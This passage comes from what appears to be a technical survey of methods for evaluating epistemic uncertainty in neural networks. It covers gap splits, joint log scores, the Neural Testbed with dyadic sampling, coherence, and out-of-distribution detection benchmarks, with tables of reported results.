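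| Method | Epistemic standard deviation: outside | Inside | Root mean squared error: outside | Inside | Log score inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 3.04 | 5.31 | 6.01 | 6.21 | −3.17 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 2.79 | 2.28 | 5.68 | 6.36 | −3.30 |
| SNGP | 0.33 | 0.31 | 5.15 | 5.93 | −3.35 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.36 | 1.45 | 5.09 | 7.27 | −3.54 |
| LUNA | 1.32 | 2.05 | 5.50 | 7.12 | −3.55 |
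| Neural linear model | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5.31 | 7.01 | −3.71 |

SNGP had very little epistemic uncertainty anywhere, but it scored better than LUNA because its predictions were accurate. Variational inference also scored better than LUNA, although its uncertainty decreased in the gap.

### Direction and size

It is much harder to tell whether an increase is the right size. A rough check is to compare the rise in epistemic variance with the rise in squared error, using the averages for the cement gap. The Gaussian process's epistemic variance rose by about 19, but its mean squared error rose by only 2.4. LUNA's rose by 2.5 and 20, respectively. The ordinary ensemble came closest, with 17 and 12. All three models pass the test of direction, but the rise in epistemic variance ranged from an eighth of the rise in squared error to eight times as much.

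Even this does not show that the Gaussian process was too uncertain or LUNA too confident. A single gap gives roughly one draw of the error, so the Gaussian process's error may have been small by chance. The noise may also differ between the gap and the rest of the data.

It can also be unclear whether uncertainty should rise or fall inside a gap. All nine methods were less uncertain inside the gap in the number of rooms. Lorsung points out that this gap is only about half a room wide, in data that span about six rooms, and that prices rise steeply across it. The gap is narrow because the split removes the middle third of the examples, and most houses have a similar number of rooms. A typical house inside the gap may therefore have more close neighbours in the training data than an unusually large house outside it. The Gaussian process, which Thakur and colleagues treat as a reference, had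 the largest fall in uncertainty, so lower uncertainty may well be correct here.

A cleaner test would be to train one model with the middle third and another without it, then compare their uncertainty at the same held-out houses. Differences between houses could not explain a difference in uncertainty between the models. The correct amount of uncertainty would still be unknown, but it would be easier to identify a model whose uncertainty did not respond to the missing data.

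### Why some models cannot widen in a gap

For some approximations, the failure is built in. Foong and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Suppose the first layer is fixed and the output weights wᵢ are independent. If hᵢ(x) is the output of unit i and c is the constant term, the variance of the network's output is

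Var[f(x)] = Var[c] + Σ Var[wᵢ] hᵢ(x)²

Each squared unit is a convex function of x, so its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. A sum of convex functions is also convex. If the variance is 0.1 on both sides of a gap, it is therefore at most 0.1 everywhere in the gap, however wide the gap is and whatever the data. If the weights can depend on each other, the formula also has terms of the form 2 Cov[wᵢ, wⱼ] hᵢ(x) hⱼ(x). When these terms are negative, they can keep the variance low at the data while it rises in between.

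Neural linear models allow this dependence, so their failures have another cause. Let φ(x) be the list of features at input x, Φ the table of features for all the training inputs, s² the noise variance and α the prior variance of each coefficient. The epistemic variance at x is

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ V φ(x),  where V⁻¹ = I/α + ΦᵀΦ/s²

The training outcomes do not appear in this formula. If the two variances are fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the training inputs are and the features the network has learned.

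Suppose there are 50 training points at x = −1 and 50 at x = 1, with s² = α = 1. If the features are a constant and x itself, the epistemic variance is (1 + x²)/101. This is 0.020 at the data and 0.010 at x = 0, so the variance is lowest in the middle of the gap. Adding a bump-shaped feature that is 1 at x = 0 and 0 at both groups of training points raises the variance at x = 0 to 1.01 and leaves the variance at the data unchanged. The mean prediction stays the same everywhere, because the bump is 0 at every training point and its coefficient keeps its prior mean of zero.

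The bump therefore gives the model its uncertainty in the gap, but ordinary training does not encourage the network to learn it, because it does not improve the fit and a penalty on large weights discourages it. Thakur and colleagues trained two neural linear models on the cubic example with a gap, one with a strong penalty and one with none. Only the model with no penalty became less certain in the gap, but the penalized model had a very slightly higher test log-likelihood. A developer who chose the penalty by that score would have picked the overconfident model. Removing the penalty did not reliably solve the problem, because whether useful features appeared depended on the network's random starting weights.

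LUNA encourages such features directly. It trains several linear predictors on the same features to fit the data, with a penalty for similar slopes. It then discards these predictors and runs Bayesian regression on the features. To choose among trained models, Thakur and colleagues kept the top 10% by validation log-likelihood and took the one whose predictors differed most. They chose settings for the other methods mainly by validation log-likelihood, so part of LUNA's advantage may come from this difference in selection. The developer also has to set the strength of the penalty, and cannot determine the right value from data outside the gap.

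### Removing a group of people

Thakur and colleagues also left groups out of the training data when they used LUNA to predict actors' ages from photographs. In one experiment, they trained on 26,375 photographs of men and tested on 10,918 new photographs of men and 10,918 of women. Compared with the training data, average epistemic uncertainty was 14% higher for the new photographs of men and 168% higher for those of women. In another experiment, they trained only on people younger than 30 or older than 40. Uncertainty was 2% higher than in training for new people in those age groups and 27% higher for people in their thirties.

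Uncertainty increased both times, as expected. The much smaller increase for people in their thirties is plausible, because their faces resemble those of people slightly younger or older. But the average error for women was only 15% larger than for men (11.78 years against 10.22), while the uncertainty was more than twice as large. Thakur and colleagues did not run other methods on these photographs, so the experiments do not show that LUNA does better on them than an ordinary ensemble.

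### Changing the amount of data

Evaluators can also vary the size of the whole training set. In the simplest case, a model estimates one unknown mean from n observations with noise variance s², starting from a prior variance of α. Its epistemic variance is

v = 1 / (1/α + n/s²)

With α = 4 and s² = 1, the variance is 4 with no data, 0.80 after one observation, 0.24 after four, 0.062 after 16 and 0.016 after 64. Once the data outweigh the prior, quadrupling the data reduces the variance to about a quarter.

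Adding data outside a gap does little to reduce the uncertainty inside it. In the bump example, going from 100 training points to 10,000 at the same two inputs would leave the variance in the middle of the gap at about 1. If most test inputs lie near the data, the average uncertainty will fall sharply whether the model's behaviour in the gap is correct or badly wrong.

Gillis and Trappenberg state the usual expectation that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data, as the posterior concentrates. Kendall and Gal found that epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, which is consistent with this expectation. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* they also argue that the large datasets common in computer vision remove most epistemic uncertainty, and that modelling aleatoric uncertainty is more effective with such datasets.

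The uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout does not always fall at the right rate as training data is added. In a simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, five times as much training data cut the variance across retrained networks by about two-thirds but barely changed dropout's estimate. With a fixed dropout rate, the method switches off the same share of units however much data there is, so its uncertainty shrinks only if the network learns to make similar predictions when those units are off.

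### When uncertainty collapses

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* varied both the amount of data and the size of the model. Besides the ensembles of image classifiers mentioned earlier, Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten simple networks with two hidden layers, and similar networks with Monte Carlo dropout. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They measured mutual information, averaged over the test images and divided by its largest possible value, log 10 for ten classes.

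They expected this measure to fall with more training data and to rise with more parameters, since a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. On MNIST it did fall with more data, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10 it rose and then fell as either the training set or the network grew. It was low for large networks with little training data, where they had expected it to be highest. The larger networks were also more accurate, so poor accuracy does not explain the low values.

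When the ensembles of image classifiers were trained on a large dataset, their epistemic uncertainty was visibly higher for images they misclassified than for those they got right. With a small training set, it was about the same for both groups, so the measure was uninformative as well as too low.

We can be more confident that mutual information should fall with more data than that it should rise with more parameters. Under exact Bayesian inference, it falls on average as data is added, so a clear rise suggests that the approximation is at fault. There is no comparable rule that it must keep rising with the number of parameters. With suitably scaled priors, very wide networks behave like a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty is fixed for a given dataset. Their uncertainty should therefore level off as they widen, but this does not explain why it would collapse.

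Fellaji and Pennerath leave the cause open and recommend studying aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together. One possibility is that networks trained on very few images make nearly uniform predictions, so mutual information is low even if the networks disagree. With more data, they might become confident but still disagree, which would raise mutual information. It would fall again once there was enough data for them to agree.

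The training procedure could contribute to this collapse. The simple networks trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, 200 on CIFAR-10. If the batch size was also fixed, a network with 500 images took about a hundredth as many training steps as one with 50,000. Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of steps would show whether the collapse comes from too little data or too little training. In either case, the ensembles' epistemic uncertainty was lowest in some of the settings where they had the least information.

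### Corrupted images

Another common test keeps the training data and corrupts the test data, for example by adding noise or blur to photographs. This makes the test inputs differ from the training inputs, as a gap split does, but it also alters the examples themselves, which can remove the information needed to predict the outcome.

Suppose a two-class classifier always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time on clean images. Its expected log score is −0.325. On blurred images it is right only 60% of the time but still gives a probability of 0.9, so its score falls to −0.984. If it lowered its probability to 0.6 on the blurred images, it would score −0.673. About half of the fall comes from the harder task and half from overconfidence. Calibration measures only the overconfidence, since a classifier that gives 0.6 on these images is perfectly calibrated even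 though its predictions are much less useful than on clean ones.

Neither measure shows whether data scarcity causes the uncertainty. If the blur hides the difference between a cat and a dog, the uncertainty is aleatoric and more training images will not remove it. If blurred cats and dogs still look different but the model was not trained on any blurred images, the uncertainty is epistemic. The accuracy of Izmailov and colleagues' HMC reference fell sharply on corrupted images, and either problem or both could have been the cause.

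Data can also be scarce when the training and test inputs come from the same source. A rare disease might account for one in a thousand scans in both sets, so the model would see very few cases of it during training.

An evaluator can separate these effects by keeping the corrupted test images fixed and adding corrupted images to the training set in stages. If the model's uncertainty tracks data scarcity, the epistemic part of that uncertainty should fall at each stage. The uncertainty that remains after many such images have been added is mostly due to the blur itself, or to limits of the model that more data will not fix.

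## Scoring several predictions together

Removing training data shows how a model responds to scarcity, but the evaluator has to retrain the model each time. An evaluator can look for similar information in a single trained model by using a joint score, which is based on the one probability the model gives to a whole batch of test outcomes. That probability depends on how much the first outcomes in the batch would change the model's predictions for the rest. These changes should be largest where the model has seen little data.

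### One probability for a whole batch

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, extend the log score from one outcome to τ outcomes. The number τ is the order of the score. For a model with a posterior π(θ | D), the joint score of order τ is the average over test batches of

log q(y₁, …, y_τ | x₁, …, x_τ) = log ∫ q(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × q(y_τ | x_τ, θ) π(θ | D) dθ

Order 1 is ordinary held-out log-likelihood. Higher orders calculate the probability of the whole batch under each parameter setting, then average over the settings. For an ensemble, this means multiplying each member's probabilities across the batch and then averaging over the members. *Evaluating model ensembles*, a short technical note, points out that the ordinary score averages over the members separately for each outcome.

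Suppose one ensemble member gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 at each of two inputs, and another gives it 0.1 at each. Averaging the members' probabilities first gives 0.5 at each input, so the probability of class 1 at both is 0.25. Multiplying each member's two probabilities first, then averaging the products, gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. But each of the two outcomes in which the labels differ then has a probability of only 0.09, against 0.25 from averaging first. Multiplying first therefore gives a better score only if the two labels tend to match. An ordinary network has a single parameter setting, so its joint prediction is the product of its separate ones.

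The joint score can also be written as a sum:

log q(y₁, …, y_τ) = log q(y₁) + log q(y₂ | y₁) + … + log q(y_τ | y₁, …, y_τ₋₁)

Each term of the joint score is the score for one outcome after the model has updated on the earlier ones by Bayes' theorem. *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference* (Kirsch, Kossen and Gal, 2022) concludes that neither the ordinary score nor the joint score is always preferable. The ordinary score estimates how well a model will predict if it stays fixed after training, and the joint score estimates how well it will predict if it keeps learning. But even if a model will never be updated, how much it would learn from the next few outcomes is some evidence of how much it doesn't know now.

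### Why the difference is largest where data is scarce

Let E be the true rule that generates the outcomes. For an exact Bayesian model, the expected regret on a batch is the mutual information between the batch and E, given the training data and the test inputs. The chain rule of mutual information splits it into one term per outcome:

I(y₁, …, y_τ; E) = I(y₁; E) + I(y₂; E | y₁) + … + I(y_τ; E | y₁, …, y_τ₋₁)

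A second model might make the same single predictions but treat the outcomes as independent. Its expected regret is the same sum without the conditioning:

I(y₁; E) + I(y₂; E) + … + I(y_τ; E)

Osband, Wen and colleagues make this comparison in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022). They note that the two sums differ noticeably only if some outcomes in the batch are informative about others. When the training data has already established the rule, earlier outcomes add little information about later ones.

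The earlier example of models A and B in a gap shows the size of the effect. The noise variance there was 1, the true mean had a posterior variance of 4, and both models' predicted mean was wrong by the same amount b throughout the gap. After k outcomes from the gap, the posterior variance falls to 4/(1 + 4k). The exact model's expected regret is 0.80 on the first outcome, 0.29 on the second and 0.05 on the tenth, and its total over all ten is 1.86. A model that doesn't learn from the outcomes and predicts a variance of 5 every time has an expected regret of 0.80 on each, or 8.05 in total. With enough training data to reduce the initial posterior variance to 0.01, the two totals would be 0.048 and 0.050.

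The regret also depends on b. The table gives the expected regret on ten outcomes from the gap.

| Model | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: noise only | 0 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| B, treating outcomes as independent | 4.05 | 5.05 | 8.05 |
| B, learning within the batch | 1.37 | 1.49 | 1.86 |

Model A still scores better if its mean happens to be right. But the penalty for model B's uncertainty now grows only with the logarithm of the batch size, because model B soon learns where the mean is, while model A repeats the same error on every outcome. Model A therefore needs a much luckier draw of b to score better. If b is drawn from the posterior, the chance that model A has the better expected score is 38% at order 1, 21% at order 10, 9% at order 100 and 3% at order 1,000. With the ordinary score, the chance stays at 38% however many test points are added.

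### The Neural Testbed

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, built a benchmark around the joint score, which they revised in 2022. It generates a fresh problem for each test, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky function. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random neural network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units. Its outputs are the true probabilities of two classes at every input.
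2. Draw between 1 and 1,000 training inputs from a normal distribution, and draw their labels from the network's probabilities.
3. Train the method under test on these examples.
4. Draw 1,000 test batches of one or ten inputs, with labels. For each batch, take the logarithm of the true probability of the labels divided by the probability the method gave them.
5. Repeat this for ten random networks at each of seven training-set sizes and three noise levels, and average the results.

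Because the true probabilities are known, the final number is an average regret, where lower is better and zero is perfect. The table gives results for seven methods, including a hypermodel, a network that generates another network's weights from a random input. Langevin sampling is the SGLD method from the earlier simulations.

| Method | Accuracy | Regret, order 1 | Regret, order 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
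| Plain network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 | 10.6 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 | 10.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 | 10.5 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 | 10.7 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 | 8.5 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 | 7.9 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 | 7.8 |

At order 1, none of the other methods is significantly better than the plain network, but the last three are clearly ahead at order 10. The ratio of each method's regret at order 10 to its regret at order 1 helps to explain why. A plain network treats outcomes as independent, so its ratio should be exactly ten, and the excess is presumably estimation error. The ordinary ensemble, dropout and Bayes by Backprop have almost the same ratio, so their members or samples disagree too little, or in the wrong ways, for the first few outcomes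 to help predict the rest.

A prior function is a random network that stays fixed while an ensemble member trains. The member's prediction is the sum of this fixed network and a trainable one. Near the training data, the trainable network learns to cancel the fixed one. Elsewhere it doesn't have to, so the members continue to differ. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) shows why an ordinary ensemble can lack this variety. In linear regression with a strictly convex loss, every member reaches the same single best solution, so the ensemble expresses no uncertainty, however little data there is. If each member is instead pulled towards its own random coefficients and trained on labels with added random noise, and the strengths of both are right, the members are exact samples from the posterior.

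Prior functions helped where data was scarce. In the two-dimensional problems, the ensembles with and without them differed significantly only with 30 training points or fewer. The difference was in their joint predictions, since their single predictions were about equal even with little data. This is the best evidence from the Testbed that the joint score responds to scarcity.

Two features of the design favoured the methods that won. Osband and colleagues chose each method's settings to minimize the order-1 regret plus a tenth of the order-10 regret, so they tuned partly on the score they reported. They tuned every method this way, but the tuning could help those with an adjustable prior more. The ensemble's prior functions also came from the same distribution as the networks that generated the data. On a real problem, a developer would have to guess that distribution. Langevin sampling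 did best without such exact knowledge, but it took orders of magnitude more computation.

### Joint scores and decisions

Wen and colleagues give an example in which single predictions lead to a poor choice. A film service recommends two films to a new customer, who is equally likely to be one of two types. The first type will almost certainly enjoy film 1 and dislike film 2, and the second type will almost certainly do the opposite. The customer therefore has a 50% chance of enjoying each of these films, compared with 62% for each of films 3 and 4. If the service picks the two films with the highest individual probabilities, it recommends films 3 and 4, and the customer will dislike both about 13% of the time. The customer would almost certainly enjoy one of films 1 and 2, but the service needs the joint prediction to see this.

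They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on τ outcomes, choosing by a model's joint prediction loses at most √(2K) in expected reward, where K is the expected KL divergence of order τ from the exact Bayesian prediction to the model's. The bound is loose at the values in the Testbed. If we treat Langevin sampling as exact, K is 0.068 for the ensemble with prior functions, so the bound on its loss is 0.37. For the plain network the bound is 0.92, close to the largest possible loss of 1.

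The Testbed's bandit experiment gives more direct evidence. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees the reward only for that action. This experiment had 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers, and a random network set each action's probability of giving a reward of 1. The agents used Thompson sampling, which means that at every step they drew one function from their posterior and took the action for which it predicted the highest reward. An agent with high uncertainty about its estimates will try various actions, while an overconfident one may settle on a poor action.

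Osband and colleagues ran six of the seven methods for 50,000 steps, leaving out Langevin sampling because it was too slow. They measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Regret correlated strongly with the order-10 score from the two-dimensional Testbed, but its correlation with the order-1 score was not significant. They found the same pattern with 2 and 10 input dimensions. When they changed the activation function or width of the networks that generated the data, the ranking of methods by joint score barely changed, but the ranking by single-outcome score sometimes reversed.

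With only six methods, much of the correlation must come from the difference between methods with prior functions and methods without them. The order-1 scores were also nearly equal, and scores that hardly vary cannot correlate strongly with anything. The experiment still shows that methods with nearly identical held-out log-likelihoods can differ greatly in how well they explore, and that a joint score can predict those differences.

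### Why random batches fail in high dimensions

The Testbed's batches work because ten random points in two dimensions are often close enough for one label to help predict another, which is rarely true in many dimensions. Osband and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with a bag of coins, each with its own probability of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each test input is a coin picked at random from the bag. An exact Bayesian model learns about a coin from its tosses, while a second model never learns because it predicts independent fair tosses for every coin.

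If the bag holds 1,000 coins, a batch of ten tosses repeats a coin only about 4% of the time. The two models' expected regrets on the batch are both about 1.93 and differ by only 0.0025. Osband and colleagues prove that the difference is at most of order τ³/M, where M is the number of coins.

Tossing one coin ten times would make the difference obvious, but it would not distinguish the exact model from a third model that learns from the tosses but treats every coin in the bag as the same coin. The third model predicts repeated tosses of one coin as well as the exact model does, even though it would be useless for choosing between coins. The table gives each model's expected regret on ten tosses, for a bag of 1,000 coins.

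| Model | Ten coins picked at random | One coin, ten times | Two coins, ten tosses in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 1.93 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| Independent fair tosses | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| All coins treated as one | 2.45 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

Only the last column, dyadic sampling, separates all three. The evaluator draws two inputs at random, called anchor points, and fills a batch of ten by picking one of the two at random each time. Most batches then contain several labels for each anchor, so the evaluator can see whether the model learns from labels at one anchor and whether it wrongly applies what it learned to the other.

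The same paper compared these schemes on logistic regression, a standard model for two-class problems, with almost noise-free labels. One agent knew the correct prior, and another gave every label a probability of one half. With random batches and five or more input dimensions, their measured regrets differed by less than a factor of two, even at order 10,000. With dyadic sampling, the regrets differed by at least a factor of two at order 10, and this continued as the dimension grew.

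The failure at order 10,000 seems to be more computational than fundamental. In five dimensions, a boundary through the origin can divide 10,000 points in at most about 8 × 10¹⁴ ways. If the labels had no noise, the correct agent's expected regret would be at most the logarithm of that number, about 34, against 6,931 for the other agent. But Osband and colleagues estimated each joint probability by averaging over 10,000 randomly drawn functions, which they judged to be enough, and hardly any such function fits all 10,000 labels. At order 10 in a hundred dimensions, no amount of computation would help much, because ten random inputs are almost unrelated to each other.

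Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic and acknowledge that someone could design an agent that does very well on it and very badly on a large random batch. They argue that two anchors are usually enough. They also show that for Gaussian processes, a model that is right about every pair of inputs is right about the whole function, though this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

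### Real test sets and copied labels

On Testbed problems with 100 input dimensions, the methods scored similarly on single outcomes and on random batches of ten, but their scores differed clearly under dyadic sampling. Prior functions still helped mainly when data was scarce, although the amount of data that counted as scarce grew with the number of dimensions.

Osband and colleagues then used ten real datasets, ranging from 120 measurements of iris flowers to 240,000 handwritten digits. They trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and on the full training sets. After tuning, no method had a significantly better average single-outcome score than a plain network, but the methods' dyadic scores differed widely. The dyadic scores correlated at 0.94 with those from the Testbed, and the finding held with the full training sets alone.

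Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, applied dyadic sampling to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added an epinet to a trained classifier. An epinet is a small network that takes one or more random numbers as extra input, so that the classifier's predictions vary from one draw to the next. The epinet hardly changed the classifier's accuracy or ordinary log score, but the classifier's joint score with the epinet was much better than that of an ensemble of 100 networks, which had about fifty times as many parameters.

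These results are harder to interpret than the simulated ones, because real test sets usually have one label per input. When an image appears five times in a batch, the evaluator copies its label five times, which amounts to assuming that the labels have no randomness. Suppose people would split evenly over whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck. A model that correctly treats each label as a fair coin toss gives five identical labels a probability of 1/32, for a score of −3.47. A model that wrongly assumes everyone would choose the same label, but doesn't know which, gives them a probability of 1/2, for a score of −0.69. Copying therefore rewards a model for mistaking aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic uncertainty.

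Osband and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that a plain network was highly accurate on held-out data, which would be impossible if the labels were very random. That is convincing for handwritten digits, but less so for two of their other datasets, which contain wine ratings and credit decisions. Even on clean data, the assumption matters most for the few ambiguous examples, where a model most needs to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) notes a similar limitation in training: a model trained to predict pairs of labels can estimate only its total uncertainty if its training data has one label per input.

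A model could also exploit exact repeats by detecting them and predicting matching labels. To check for this, Osband and colleagues cropped and flipped each copy of an ImageNet photograph differently. The joint losses rose, but the comparison between methods stayed much the same. This check addresses exact repeats but not copied labels, because every altered photograph keeps the original label.

### Scoring the correlations alone

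In *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) had already rejected joint log-likelihood on random batches as a way to compare regression models, because the points in a random batch are usually too far apart to be correlated, and the joint score depended almost entirely on the models' predictions at individual points. They wanted to measure posterior predictive correlations, which describe how a model's error at one input should relate to its error at another. If this correlation is high, finding that the model's prediction is too low at one input should raise its prediction at the other.

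With simulated data, the correct correlations between predictions can be calculated and compared with each model's. With real data, a cross-normalized score can be used instead. The evaluator replaces a model's means and variances with those of a reference model, keeps the model's own correlations, and computes the joint score on batches of five points that are highly correlated under the reference model. Each model serves as the reference in turn. On simulated data, this score agreed well with the comparison against the correct correlations.

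They ranked seven methods on eight standard regression datasets, from 0 for the best to 6 for the worst. HMC had the best average rank, 1.8, followed by an ensemble at 1.9 and a Gaussian process at 2.0. Bayes by Backprop averaged 4.4. Monte Carlo dropout came last at 4.7, even though its ordinary log-likelihoods were good. It did well on one dataset, the naval data, with an average rank of 1.4.

Wen and colleagues object to the claim that joint log-likelihood adds little because, unlike single-outcome scores, it guarantees good decisions. The two positions are compatible, since the guarantee holds for any batch that matters to the decision but does not imply that a random batch will reveal differences between models. On the Testbed, random batches revealed large differences in two dimensions. In high dimensions, Osband and colleagues had the same problem with uncorrelated points as Wang and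 colleagues, and both groups solved it by choosing related inputs.

The remedies measure different things, however. Dyadic sampling uses each model's own probabilities, so a model that understates its uncertainty scores worse. Dividing all of a model's epistemic standard deviations by ten does not change the correlations between function values, so a model can have perfect correlations and uncertainty bands that are far too narrow. This may be one reason the ordinary ensemble did well in Wang and colleagues' ranking but no better than a plain network on the Testbed, although the tasks also differed. Both the pattern and the size of the uncertainty matter for data scarcity.

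### Whether models learn as their joint predictions imply

Joint scoring is still in use. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) evaluates uncertainty models by dyadic sampling at order 10. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025), which is about models that build objects through a series of choices, cites the quality of joint predictions as a reason to use epistemic networks for exploration.

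Summing one-step predictions assumes that the model updates by Bayes' theorem, an assumption that recent work has also questioned. In practice, developers usually retrain a network or adjust its weights by some approximate method, so the joint score describes updates the model never makes. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model does update. A model is coherent, by the paper's definition, if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it would make after seeing new data, weighted by how likely it considers that data. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.5. If its prediction would rise to 0.8 after a head and fall to 0.4 after a tail, the average is 0.6, so the model is incoherent.

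Their measure of incoherence compares this systematic shift with how much the updates vary, and the only labels it needs are those the model generates. They studied several methods of choosing the next data point that are equivalent for a coherent model. With every approximate model they tried, the methods chose different points in a substantial share of cases. But how much harm those differences did depended mainly on the models' predictive accuracy, so they treat incoherence as a warning sign rather than a final judgment of a model. A model can also be coherent and wrong. For example, a model that never learns is perfectly coherent, because updating it doesn't change its predictions.

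Kirsch and colleagues note that joint probabilities can be hard to estimate in practice. Estimating one requires finding parameter samples that fit the whole batch, which becomes difficult when a network has many parameters and the evaluator has few samples. In principle, joint predictions could replace retraining when new data arrives. After their first experiments, on handwritten digits with Monte Carlo dropout, they were unsure whether current approximations are good enough for this.

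### Using joint scores in a gap

Joint scoring partly fixes held-out log-likelihood as a test of whether uncertainty tracks data scarcity. In the gap example, it made an overconfident model much less likely to win by luck, but one gap was still not enough to judge the size of the uncertainty. Model C, which assumed an epistemic variance of 16 when the correct value was 4, beats the exact model in about 17% of draws at both order 1 and order 10, and the figure stays there as the order grows. Once both models have learned the mean, the only lasting difference between their scores comes from the probability density each assigned in advance to that one value of b. Judging the size of the uncertainty therefore requires more gaps or more simulated problems.

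The joint score also averages over inputs, so a gap that few test inputs fall in can still have little effect on the total. If 1% of test inputs lie in the gap, only about 2% of dyadic batches will have an anchor there. To test whether uncertainty tracks scarcity, an evaluator should therefore draw whole batches from sparse regions and report their scores separately from those for well-covered regions.

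Gap splits would supply such batches, because the evaluator could score groups of neighbouring points from the removed third together. Each point has its own real outcome, so the evaluator would not need to copy labels. The test would work best if the model's error changed slowly across the gap. If the error changed sign from one point to the next, as it would for the rapidly oscillating function with the same training data as x³, the first outcomes would be little help in predicting the others.

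To score predictions jointly, the evaluator would need several related outcomes from each sparse region, where outcomes are scarce by definition, and a model that can make joint predictions. An ordinary network can't express the difference between noise and ignorance through joint predictions, so its joint score in a sparse region would add no information beyond its scores on single predictions.

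## Detecting inputs from outside the training distribution

The most common substitute for held-out log-likelihood is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Researchers train a model on one dataset, mix test inputs from that dataset with inputs from another, and check whether the model's epistemic uncertainty separates the two groups. Unlike joint scoring, this test doesn't need outcomes from sparse regions.

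### Unfamiliar inputs as missing data

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector flags against the share of in-distribution inputs it flags by mistake, as the detection threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model's epistemic uncertainty is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for three familiar inputs and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 for three unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

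The argument for this test is that unfamiliar inputs are the clearest case of missing data. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) relates epistemic uncertainty to the density of training inputs, and gives the example of a classifier trained on cows and camels that receives a picture of a screwdriver. With a separate out-of-distribution dataset, the evaluator knows that nearby training data is missing, which is hard to establish for an ordinary test input.

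The test also needs no labels for the OOD inputs. Held-out log-likelihood could not score the screwdriver, because its correct label is not among the model's classes. Unlike the log score, the test uses the model's epistemic uncertainty directly, so it can distinguish two models that make identical predictions. If a model's epistemic uncertainty does not rise for a screwdriver, there seems little reason to trust it to reveal subtler gaps in the training data.

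### A current protocol and its results

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software library with a benchmark, compared more than twenty methods on ImageNet. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Start from a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and apply each method to it using ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
2. Collect near-OOD images, which resemble the training classes, and far-OOD images, which do not. The near sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from easily confused classes, and NINCO, whose creators inspected 5,879 images one by one to exclude the training classes. The far sets are iNaturalist, which shows plant and animal species, and Textures.
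3. Compute the epistemic uncertainty of every image, using the measure from the paper that introduced the method. Cut the larger test set down to the size of the smaller one.
4. Calculate the AUROC for each OOD set, then average over the near sets, the far sets and three training runs.

They ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. The table gives the AUROC for a selection of methods.

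| Method | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
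| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| DDU (density of network features) | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network (evidential) | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

Credal methods, which represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions, did best. The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so its lead of 0.008 to 0.024 over the ensemble comes from how it calculates uncertainty. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any of the networks assigns to each class, and measures epistemic uncertainty by the range of entropies those limits allow.

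Both evidential methods did worse than the single network in every column. A third method, the natural posterior network, had an AUROC of 0.22 on the far sets for CIFAR-10, so its epistemic uncertainty was usually higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. A weak result for evidential deep learning is unsurprising, because a penalty term in its loss largely determines the spread of the second-order distribution.

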